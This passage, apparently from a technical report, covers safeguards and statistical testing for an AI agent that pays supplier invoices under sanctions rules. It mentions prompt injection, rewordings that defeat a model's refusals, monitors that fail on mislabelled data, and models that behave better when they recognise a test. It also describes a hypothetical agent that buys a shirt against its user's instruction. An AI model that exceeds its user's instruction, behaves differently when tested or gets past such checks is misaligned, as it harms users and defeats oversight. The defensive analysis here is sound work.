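An agent can also learn from a reviewer's answers as it works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that begins with no experience. At each step t, the agent sees a situation xₜ and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The agent never observes this payoff.

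The agent's goal is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's. Even an agent with a 99.999% chance of avoiding a violation on each payment has only about a 14% chance of making 200,000 payments without one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. They also gave an algorithm and proved that, under certain assumptions, its regret and rate of questions both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

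One assumption is local generalisation. It requires that advice for one situation remain nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

When an agent in situation x follows the mentor's advice for another situation, x′, it takes the action π(x′) instead of the right one, π(x). The difference in safety between the two actions, measured by the payoff μₜ, is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

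The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. In the most demanding version, where an adversary can choose each situation, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make.

The agent asks in unfamiliar cases. Each answer also covers similar situations, so unfamiliar cases become rarer and the agent can ask less often. It also gets better at predicting the mentor's choice, because the class of policies is learnable.

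This can take a very long time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that pursue rewards where some actions are irreversible. Its bound on total regret (here, lost reward) grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With 10 features, and ignoring constants, the bound on average loss per step falls by only about 43% over the first 200,000 steps.

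Sanctions also fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. Two suppliers may look identical to the agent even though a blocked person secretly owns one of them, so the agent can't safely treat a reviewer's approval of one as approval of the other. The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed, but a new sanctions programme can change overnight which payments are allowed. The theorem therefore supports asking about unfamiliar payees, but it doesn't justify setting a date after which the agent can stop asking. It also compares the agent only with its mentor, so a mentor who misses prohibited payees limits how safe the agent can become.

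### Reviewers who miss prohibited payees

If the firm's screening flags 2% of its 200,000 invoices, it creates 4,000 reviews a year, or about 16 each working day, at a cost of $80,000. Only about 20 invoices a year are prohibited, so even if the screening catches them all, at least 199 of every 200 alerts are false.

People find it hard to stay alert when true cases are so rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking company records is a different task, so the study points to a risk but doesn't estimate this firm's miss rate. But sanctions analysts do miss true cases, as the Bank of America settlement showed.

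Automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, can add to the problem. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of it, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. If the agent gives the reviewer a persuasive explanation of why a doubtful supplier is probably lawful, the reviewer may simply agree.

A reviewer who misses a share m of prohibited payees changes both of the agent's thresholds. If p is the probability that the payee is prohibited, a review now has an expected cost of $20 + $400,000 × m × p. Paying without review is cheaper when

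p < 20/(400,000 × (1 − m)),

and refusing without review is cheaper when

p > 30/(50 + 400,000 × m).

The table assumes that reviewers never turn away a lawful payee.

| Prohibited payees the reviewer misses | Pay without review below | Refuse without review above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 3 in 5 |
| 1% | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 135 |
| 10% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 1,335 |
| 30% | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 4,002 |

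Reviewer errors barely change the threshold for paying but greatly lower the threshold for refusing. A payee with an even chance of being prohibited can safely be sent to a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses 10% of prohibited payees, sending that payee to review has an expected cost of about $20,000, compared with $25 for refusing it. At a miss rate above 60%, review is never the best choice.

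In the flagged group, an average of 1 in 200 invoices is prohibited. A reviewer who misses 10% would let through 2 of the 20 prohibited invoices, for a total cost of $880,000 including the reviews. Refusing all 4,000 flagged invoices would cost $199,000. Having two people check each one independently would cost about $240,000, because only 1% of the prohibited invoices would get past both. Double review is therefore cheaper than refusal if a needless refusal costs more than about $60, which is likely when it means losing a regular supplier. Double review also spares lawful payees from being refused.

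The two reviewers must work independently. If both read the same summary from the agent, they will tend to miss the same cases. Each should read the original records and write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation or the other reviewer's answer.

Twenty prohibited invoices a year are too few to measure how often reviewers miss them. For about $2,000, the firm can add 100 realistic test cases to the queue, with software that blocks their payment. If reviewers miss 10, their true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The test cases also make prohibited payees less rare in the queue, which may help reviewers stay alert.

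The firm should also limit how many invoices each person reviews. If doubling the queue to 8,000 raised the miss rate from 10% to 30%, four more prohibited invoices a year would get through. They would cost $1.6 million, and the extra reviews would cost another $80,000.

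## Checks that run outside the model

A firm can enforce a rule with ordinary software that sits between the agent and the commit step. This software gives the same answer to the same request, and text in a prompt or an invoice cannot change its rules, so it is well suited to enforcing the firm's hard limits. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends enforcing important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where possible, because filters that inspect the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss violations.

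Checks outside the model work only if the agent has no way to pay without going through them. The firm should give its bank credentials to a separate payment program and not to the agent. The agent sends that program a request with the payee, account number, amount and invoice number, and the program runs its checks and either pays or refuses.

### One invoice, five checks

In the earlier example of the $30,000 invoice, suppose nobody at the firm knows that the supplier of machine parts has been sold to a listed person. A reviewer approved the invoice on Monday, and the agent asks to pay it on Friday.

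| Check | Result for this invoice | What the check can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List screening | Passes, because none of the supplier's details are on the list | A listed party that changed its name but kept its phone number | An unlisted company with a blocked owner |
| Spending cap | Passes, because the cap is $50,000 per payment | A misplaced decimal point | A prohibited payment of ordinary size |
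| Approved payees | Passes, because the firm approved this supplier years ago | A fraudster's invoice with a new account number | An approved supplier that has changed hands |
| Bound approval | Passes, because the payee, account and amount match Monday's approval | A change to the invoice after approval | A fact that nobody recorded |
| Signing | Passes, because the payment program signs what the reviewer approved | Changes on the way to the bank, and requests that skip the other checks | Anything that was already wrong at signing |

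Every check works as designed, and the firm still makes a prohibited payment.

Spending caps help least with this kind of error, because most of the estimated $400,000 cost doesn't depend on the amount paid. Caps are more useful against a fault that produces many payments, but only if they limit the total paid.

When each payee has its own cap, the total an agent can spend can grow without anyone noticing. Ten approved payees capped at $50,000 a month each allow the agent to spend $500,000 a month, and adding an eleventh raises that to $550,000 without changing any individual cap. Dakota's payment software therefore lets users add a payee only if the rule also limits the total amount or number of payments.

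### Knight Capital and the market access rule

US stockbrokers must run checks like these under the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker that sends orders directly to an exchange needs automated controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders that look like mistakes, and orders for securities that the customer may not trade. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

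On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server started up. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders and traded about 397 million shares. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in the first case under its market access rule.

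A firm whose agent makes payments should therefore test that its limit blocks payments that exceed it, not just check that a limit has been set. It should also cap the number of payments per hour. At about 800 invoices a working day, a cap of 200 an hour would rarely delay normal business but would limit how many payments a runaway program could make.

The comparison is limited because Knight's error was obvious from the volume of its orders, while a single payment to a blocked supplier looks like any other payment. A firm that copied only the trading controls would miss that payment.

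### Rules that a program can read

The payment program needs its rules in a form it can apply without interpretation. Common policy languages mostly cover what a user may or may not do. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that agents need a language that also covers duties, waivers and priority among rules. "Deontic" means concerned with what is permitted, forbidden or required.

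Their prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each tool call and reduces it to the actor, the action and what the action affects. A logic engine then permits or prohibits the action. If no rule applies or the engine fails, the prototype blocks the action, a policy called default deny. In early measurements, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

One of their examples concerns a payments agent:

- **Prohibition:** the agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
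- **Permission:** it may make the payment with an approval from a treasury authority that the policy names.
- **Duty:** if it makes the payment, it must file a report with the US Treasury's financial crime bureau within 15 days.
- **Waiver:** it need not file the report if the other party belongs to an exempt class.
- **Priority:** the permission outranks the prohibition, and the waiver outranks the duty.

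Explicit priorities between rules matter for sanctions. A treasury officer's approval should override the firm's own limit on large payments but never the ban on paying blocked parties. An OFAC licence should override that ban for the transactions it covers. In Cedar, a widely used policy language, a prohibition always overrides a permission. That default is safe, but the firm would have to write each licence into the prohibition as an exception.

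The language can also apply a rule to a whole category. If the firm classifies subsidiaries of blocked companies as a kind of blocked party in its data, one prohibition covers all of them, including any the firm adds to the data later. Someone still has to find out and record who owns each subsidiary.

Joshi and colleagues also want to prevent "authority creep", in which staff gradually relax an agent's limits until it has powers that nobody consciously granted. In their system, raising a limit requires a policy change, and each decision record identifies the policy version in force.

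Writing complete rules is harder than it looks. The published payments example contains no permission for ordinary payments, so under default deny the agent could not make even a small one without treasury approval. This omission causes needless refusals. If the program allowed anything that no rule prohibited, a forgotten rule could let through a payment that should have been blocked.

Software also can't guarantee that someone fulfils a duty. Joshi and colleagues' method registers each duty, tracks its deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. For a frozen deposit, the firm should set the alarm to reach a person well before OFAC's limit of 10 business days.

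### Rules that depend on earlier events

Some rules require a record of what has already happened. If a reviewer has refused a payee, for example, the agent should not pay that payee later in response to a differently worded invoice. Writing the firm's records as a sequence of events e₁, e₂ and so on, the rule is:

if eᵢ is a refusal of payee s, and j > i, then eⱼ must not be a payment to s.

A reviewer who changes the decision would need to record an explicit reversal, which the rule would then treat as an exception.

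In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a monitor that applies rules of this form to European data protection law. For instance, it blocks a marketing email unless the customer has already consented to marketing. In one of their examples, a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday". The monitor ignores the claim because only the application's consent system can record consent. A payment program should likewise ignore a statement on an invoice that a reviewer has already cleared it.

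With perfect labels on the data in each event, no attack on the monitor succeeded. When the researchers introduced errors into 10% of the labels, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the monitor raised false alarms in up to 16% of cases. The rules were the same in both tests, so the label errors caused the failures. A firm can reduce such errors by taking account numbers and amounts from structured records instead of having a model extract them from a scanned invoice.

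### Approvals that go out of date

An approval that was correct when given can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review. If the payment system checks only that an approval exists, it will pay the claim without that review.

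The remedy separates a person's or agent's approval from the software's permission to act on it. The software stores the facts, policy version and authority behind each approval. If any of these change, the permission lapses permanently, even if the old value returns. The software checks again immediately before payment, and it must prevent new information from arriving between that check and the payment.

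The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases through this design and through a simpler one that never rechecked an approval. The cases included 23 actions that were wrong given the final facts. The simpler design let 15 of them take effect, while this design let through one, which became wrong only after the software had sent it. The improvement required more staff time because this design sent 14 of 43 actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler one.

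This demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate its benefit in practice. The researchers wrote the rules and the cases, and they compared their design with one that could not recheck anything. A program that only applied the current rules at the moment of payment would also catch the $7,200 claim. Binding the approval to its facts adds protection when a change breaks no rule but might have led the reviewer to decide differently.

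For the machine parts invoice, the approval should depend on the supplier's owners as well as its account number and the amount. If a company registry reports the sale on Wednesday, Monday's approval lapses and the payment program holds Friday's payment. The check won't stop the payment if the registry doesn't report the sale until the following week.

The firm also has to choose which changes matter. In a stress test with only irrelevant changes, a version that treated every change as important made 74 repeat decisions, while the selective version made none. When OFAC publishes a new edition of its list, the software should screen pending payees against it and cancel only the approvals of those that now match. But if the firm leaves a relevant fact off the list of dependencies, an outdated approval will remain in force.

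### Compliance checks inside a stablecoin transfer

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually by tracking a currency such as the dollar. Programs on a blockchain can control its transfer, so a payment system can build the compliance check into the transfer itself. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) demonstrates this with a buying agent, a selling agent and a compliance agent.

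The buying agent signs a payment authorisation, and the compliance agent submits it to a policy wrapper, a program on the blockchain that checks sanctions and source-of-funds rules and returns "pass", "fail" or "pending". After a pass, the payment settles immediately and the blockchain records the result.

"Pending" means evidence is missing. In the demonstration, a payment is large enough that the buyer must show where the money came from. The compliance agent proposes splitting it in two. The smaller part settles, and the rest goes into escrow, where a program holds it until the buyer supplies the evidence.

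A firm should not use this split for a possible sanctions match, because even the smaller payment is a violation if the supplier turns out to be blocked. The firm should hold the whole sum until a person has resolved the match.

Building the check into the transfer makes it harder to skip, provided the agent's wallet cannot send tokens by another route. This helps because a stablecoin payment can settle before anyone can intervene. But See and Tan's two scenarios show only that the process runs, not how many blocked payees the sanctions check would miss, and moving a sanctions list onto a blockchain does not make it more complete.

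### What a signed mandate proves

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

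AP2's main safeguard is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies what it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a particular purchase. Ordinary code, not a language model, must check that the purchase fits the limits.

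According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, those limits can cover payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the frequency and the date. The budget limit works only if someone keeps a running total. The protocol also instructs the agent's software not to use one open mandate for overlapping purchases, but it lets payment companies decide whether to reject them. A firm should therefore keep the agent's signing key in ordinary software that tracks earlier purchases, as the documentation suggests.

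Valid mandates and receipts are good evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw. They don't prove that the user wanted the purchase, because the agent drafts the mandate and a hurried user may sign a bad draft. The protocol also leaves dispute procedures to others.

The evidence is weaker without a mandate. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access the user granted earlier. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge, but no record connects them. A shop that followed AP2 should have refused the order because there was no mandate.

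Even an accurate mandate may not be a defence to a sanctions violation. If the firm signs a mandate that lists the machine parts supplier as an allowed payee, every check in the protocol can succeed, and the record would then show that the firm authorised a prohibited payment.

### Escrow and insurance

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which sets rules for who pays when an agent fails. For work such as writing a report, the customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent delivered the work. For tasks that put the customer's own money at risk, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, who charges a premium and may require the agent's provider to deposit collateral.

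In one example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays the customer's loss up to an agreed limit, and the provider may lose its collateral. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that Hua told Fortune the aim is to "formalize what happens financially" when the model isn't perfect.

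Collateral gives the provider a reason to prevent failures, but otherwise the arrangement moves the loss without making it less likely. It also works poorly for sanctions. The payment for machine parts goes to the right account, in the right amount, and the parts arrive. An evaluator who compared the result with the agreement would call the job a success, so the underwriter would owe nothing unless the policy expressly covered sanctions violations. Even then, OFAC could penalise the firm.

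Rare failures are also hard to price. In a simulation, Hua and colleagues calculate the underwriter's estimate of the risk as

p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp,

where p is the true chance of failure, fn is the share of failures the underwriter misses and fp is the share of sound payments it wrongly flags. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, as for prohibited payees, and the underwriter misses no failures but wrongly flags 1% of sound payments. Its estimate is then about 1%, or 100 times the true risk. Before any adjustment for collateral or profit, covering a $30,000 payment would cost about $300 instead of $3.

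### What fixed checks cannot see

The main objection to relying on fixed checks is that they can use only what someone has written down. Hidden owners are missing from the data, lists go out of date, and a forged ownership certificate can satisfy a rule that requires a certificate. People who evade sanctions can also learn the rules and arrange their affairs to pass the checks.

Adding more explicit rules to the payment program solves part of the problem. The program can refuse to run if the sanctions list is more than a day old, which would have exposed a failure like Bank of America's outdated directory much sooner. It can also require a recent ownership record from a company registry instead of a certificate from the supplier. But registries can be wrong too, and fixed rules can't cover every form of concealment.

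The model is better suited to looking for what the rules miss. It can read a news report about a supplier's sale, detect that a new director shares an address with a listed person, or flag a certificate that contradicts an earlier one. The firm can use these abilities safely if it lets the model add a hold but never remove one. When the model finds evidence that a name match is false, it should attach the evidence for a reviewer and leave the hold in place.

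This division limits the damage from the model's mistakes. A false suspicion costs a $20 review, and a missed warning leaves the firm no worse off than with fixed checks alone, as long as nobody relaxes those checks because the model is there. In the earlier screening example, about one prohibited payment a year was among the 180,000 invoices that raised no suspicion. If the model sent 1% of those invoices to reviewers who made no mistakes, the reviews would cost $36,000. They would cover that cost if the model caught at least 9% of the prohibited payments in that group, or about one every 11 years.

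For the machine parts invoice, the model might find a report of the sale on Thursday. It would record the report and its source as a doubt about ownership. Monday's approval would then lapse, and the payment program would hold the payment until a reviewer had checked the owners. If the reviewer confirmed the sale, the firm would add the supplier to its own list of blocked parties, so that ordinary software would stop the next invoice even if the model missed the problem.

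## Testing for an error that should almost never happen

Before the firm relies on an agent and the checks around it, it has to find out how often prohibited payments still get through. Its risk budget of 0.1 prohibited payments a year allows one in every 2 million invoices. An agent that made ten times as many prohibited payments would still have a 95% chance of processing 10,000 ordinary test invoices without an error, so passing such a test is very little evidence that the agent is within the budget.

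### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a prohibited payment with probability p on each invoice, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes none in n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

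The 95% means that if the agent's true error rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the firm knew before the test.

To support an error rate of 1 in 2 million, the firm would need about 6 million error-free trials on ordinary invoices, or 30 years of business. It would also have to confirm that each payee was lawful, which would cost $120 million at $20 a review.

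### Testing prohibited payees separately

Almost all of those 6 million trials would be wasted. An agent can make a prohibited payment only when the payee is prohibited, and only about 600 of the 6 million payees would be. The firm can skip the rest by splitting the rate in two:

rate of prohibited payments = share of payees that are prohibited × share of those that the agent pays.

If 1 payee in 10,000 is prohibited, the target of 1 in 2 million means a miss rate of 0.5%. Applying the rule of three to that rate gives the earlier figure of 600 clean trials on prohibited payees.

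An agent must be much better than the target to pass such a test reliably. An agent that misses 0.1% of prohibited payees, a fifth of what the budget allows, still has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 600 trials. Its miss rate would have to be about 0.01% for a 94% chance of no misses.

An agent that refuses everyone would also pass, so the firm needs a second test on lawful payees. This test can be small because needless refusals are common enough to show up in a small sample. If the agent refuses 20 of 1,000 lawful invoices, its true rate of needless refusals is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%.

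Both tests should cover the whole payment system, with software that blocks the actual transfers. If the agent sends a prohibited payee to review and a reviewer clears it, that counts as a miss.

### What the 600 trials assume

The bound applies to real payments only if the test cases resemble them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Suppose an agent catches every payee that resembles a listed party but misses 10% of companies with a hidden blocked owner. If those companies make up a fifth of real prohibited payees, its overall miss rate is 2%, four times the target. If only 6 of the 600 test cases have hidden owners and the firm copied the rest from OFAC's list, the agent has a 53% chance of passing with no misses. With 120 such cases,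 it would almost certainly fail.

The calculation also assumes that the firm knows what share of its payees are prohibited. Even if the firm found every case in a year and counted twenty, the long-run average could still be about 31 a year. If the true share were 1 in 2,000, a 0.5% miss rate would lead to one prohibited payment every two years instead of every ten. The firm could multiply a pessimistic estimate of the share by a pessimistic estimate of the miss rate, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. Repeating the calculation with several plausible shares is clearer.

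Test cases aren't independent if they have too much in common. If a developer writes 20 stories about hidden owners and changes the names to make 30 versions of each, the agent may handle all 30 versions alike. The firm would then have 20 independent trials, not 600, and a test with no misses would rule out only miss rates above 14%.

A similar problem arises when a firm uses one copy of a model to check another, because the copies will tend to miss the same payees. If each copy misses 5% of prohibited payees, the two together could still miss close to 5%, whereas two independent checks with the same error rate would miss 0.25%.

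Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail on an input that another version has failed on. The firm should therefore run both checks on the same prohibited cases and count how many get past both, instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

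Payees who try to avoid detection undermine the test further. They look for cases that the agent gets wrong and can reuse any trick that works, so misses come in clusters. Small changes in wording can be enough to cause an error. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to trick anyone. For one request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the open model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A random sample of past cases cannot show what a determined payee would find, so the firm should also pay people to try to get prohibited payments through. These attempts can reveal faults, but they don't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary cases. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does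 in real use.

### The limits that aircraft engineers met

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem with aircraft software, which was commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, for its first failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such reliability.

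Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates (the prior) and updates them as evidence arrives. An observer who begins with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a firm whose only evidence is one year without a failure should give even odds that the next year will also pass without one.

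A developer's record adds less evidence than one might expect. If all n earlier products met a target and the observer again began with no opinion, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that chance is 90%.

Payment agents are easier to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli noted that very reliable systems can be testable if they act rarely and testers can run them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 16 days for a system that acts once a month and 1.14 million years for one that acts ten times a second. A thousand copies of a payment agent, each taking 30 seconds per invoice, could process 6 million invoices in about two days.

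It is harder to know whether each decision was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheaper computing had made long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results now mattered more. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. In a payment test, the firm knows the right answer for a case it invented, but not whether the case is realistic. When the case comes from a real supplier, the firm knows it is realistic but doesn't know the right answer.

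### Combining tests with earlier evidence

A firm may have other evidence about its agent, such as results from an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with a new test, but it normally requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and few people could defend one that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that this method gives the least favourable conclusion from all the priors that fit those statements.

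Suppose earlier evidence makes the firm 90% confident that its agent misses no more than 0.1% of prohibited payees. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly 0.1%. It puts the other 10% just above the 0.5% limit, where an unacceptable agent has the best chance of passing. After n clean trials, the firm's confidence that the miss rate is within the limit is at least

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ).

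The firm's confidence is 95% after 200 clean trials and 99% after 600. The earlier evidence has saved about 400 trials. If the firm had started with 50% confidence, it would need about 730 clean trials to reach 95%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to calculate the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in the future. For this firm, that could be the probability of a year without a prohibited payment. Another extension drops the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

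The result still depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence for the strong claims made for particular ways of developing software. Strigini (2025) observed in a talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that even expensive analyses claiming that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong". A vendor's high score on general benchmarks would not justify 90% confidence about hidden owners, but a good result from the previous version on realistic cases might justify some of that confidence if the new version changed little.

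*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a pessimistic bound can distort later decisions. After 600 clean trials, a miss rate at the 0.5% bound would cost the firm $40,000 a year. If the firm had started by treating all miss rates as equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.17%, which implies a cost of about $13,000. The firm should use the bound to check whether it is within its risk budget, and the average to decide whether another precaution is worth its price. If it used the bound for the second decision, it could pay for reviews that cost more than they save.

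### Estimating outputs that nobody has seen

Researchers have also developed ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares four methods for estimating how often a small model with one, two or four layers would choose a particular token on random inputs. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, while each method could use only about 65,000.

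Two of the methods use importance sampling, which chooses inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that choice. If an input has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, each occurrence of the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Testing prohibited payees separately is a simple case. Their share of the test is 10,000 times their share of real invoices, so each miss counts as 1/10,000.

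The other two methods work without finding an input that triggers the output. The better of them records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4 billion artificial ones. It works well only if the two parts vary independently, which is not generally true.

Importance sampling was more accurate. On the four-layer model, the best method was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for guessing the same probability every time. Both figures include a correction that used the true probabilities, which a firm would not have. If the true rate were 1 in 2 million, a fivefold error could give an estimate of 1 in 400,000 or 1 in 10 million. A firm processing 200,000 invoices a year would then expect one violation every two years or one every 50 years.

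Parulekar and Liu later tested these methods without the correction and found that importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the one before, make an event with a 1 in a million chance. The method returned zero less often, but they warn that its estimates are not certified bounds.

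Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to complete answers. They changed a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the results to estimate probabilities for the original. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

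Their results also show why one run per test case is too few. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A firm whose agent's decisions vary between runs should therefore test each prohibited case more than once, although 10 runs on one payee do not replace trials on 10 different payees.

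Changing a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, which a firm that rents a model usually lacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. The researchers used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. This method also works in steps, moving toward prompts that produce increasingly long answers. Because a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

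None of these studies tested an agent that makes payments, but a firm can borrow their idea of measuring how close the agent comes to failing. Suppose the agent sends all 600 prohibited payees to review, but for 40 of them it estimates the chance that the payee is prohibited at only just above 1 in 20,000, the threshold below which it pays. The count of misses is zero, but a small change in the agent's estimates could lead it to pay those 40.

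### After the first failure

Now suppose the agent pays one of the 600 prohibited payees. The firm needs the miss rate at which the chance of one failure or none is 5%. If λ is the expected number of failures in the test, the equation is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05,

which gives λ ≈ 4.74. The upper bound rises from 3/n to 4.74/n. Similar calculations give the other rows:

| Failures | Upper bound after 600 trials | Prohibited payments a year at that bound | Trials needed to support 0.5% |
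|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.10 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.16 | 950 |
| 2 | 1.05% | 0.21 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 1.29% | 0.26 | 1,550 |

The firm should decide before the test how many failures it will allow. If it plans 600 trials and adds 350 only after a failure, the probability that an agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes rises from 5% to about 7.5%. Planning 950 trials and allowing one failure keeps that probability at 5%. An agent with a miss rate of 0.1% would also pass 75% of the time, compared with 55% in a test of 600 trials with no failures allowed.

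If the developer fixes the failed case and runs the same 600 again, a clean result is likely whether or not the agent has improved on new payees, because it already passed the other 599. The fix may only have taught the agent to recognise one supplier's name. It may also have caused new errors, because a change to a model's prompt or training can affect its decisions on any invoice. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix worked.

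Each further fix also tends to help less, because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing the third bug cut the failure rate by a factor of about 40, while removing the next three together cut it by a factor of only 3.4.

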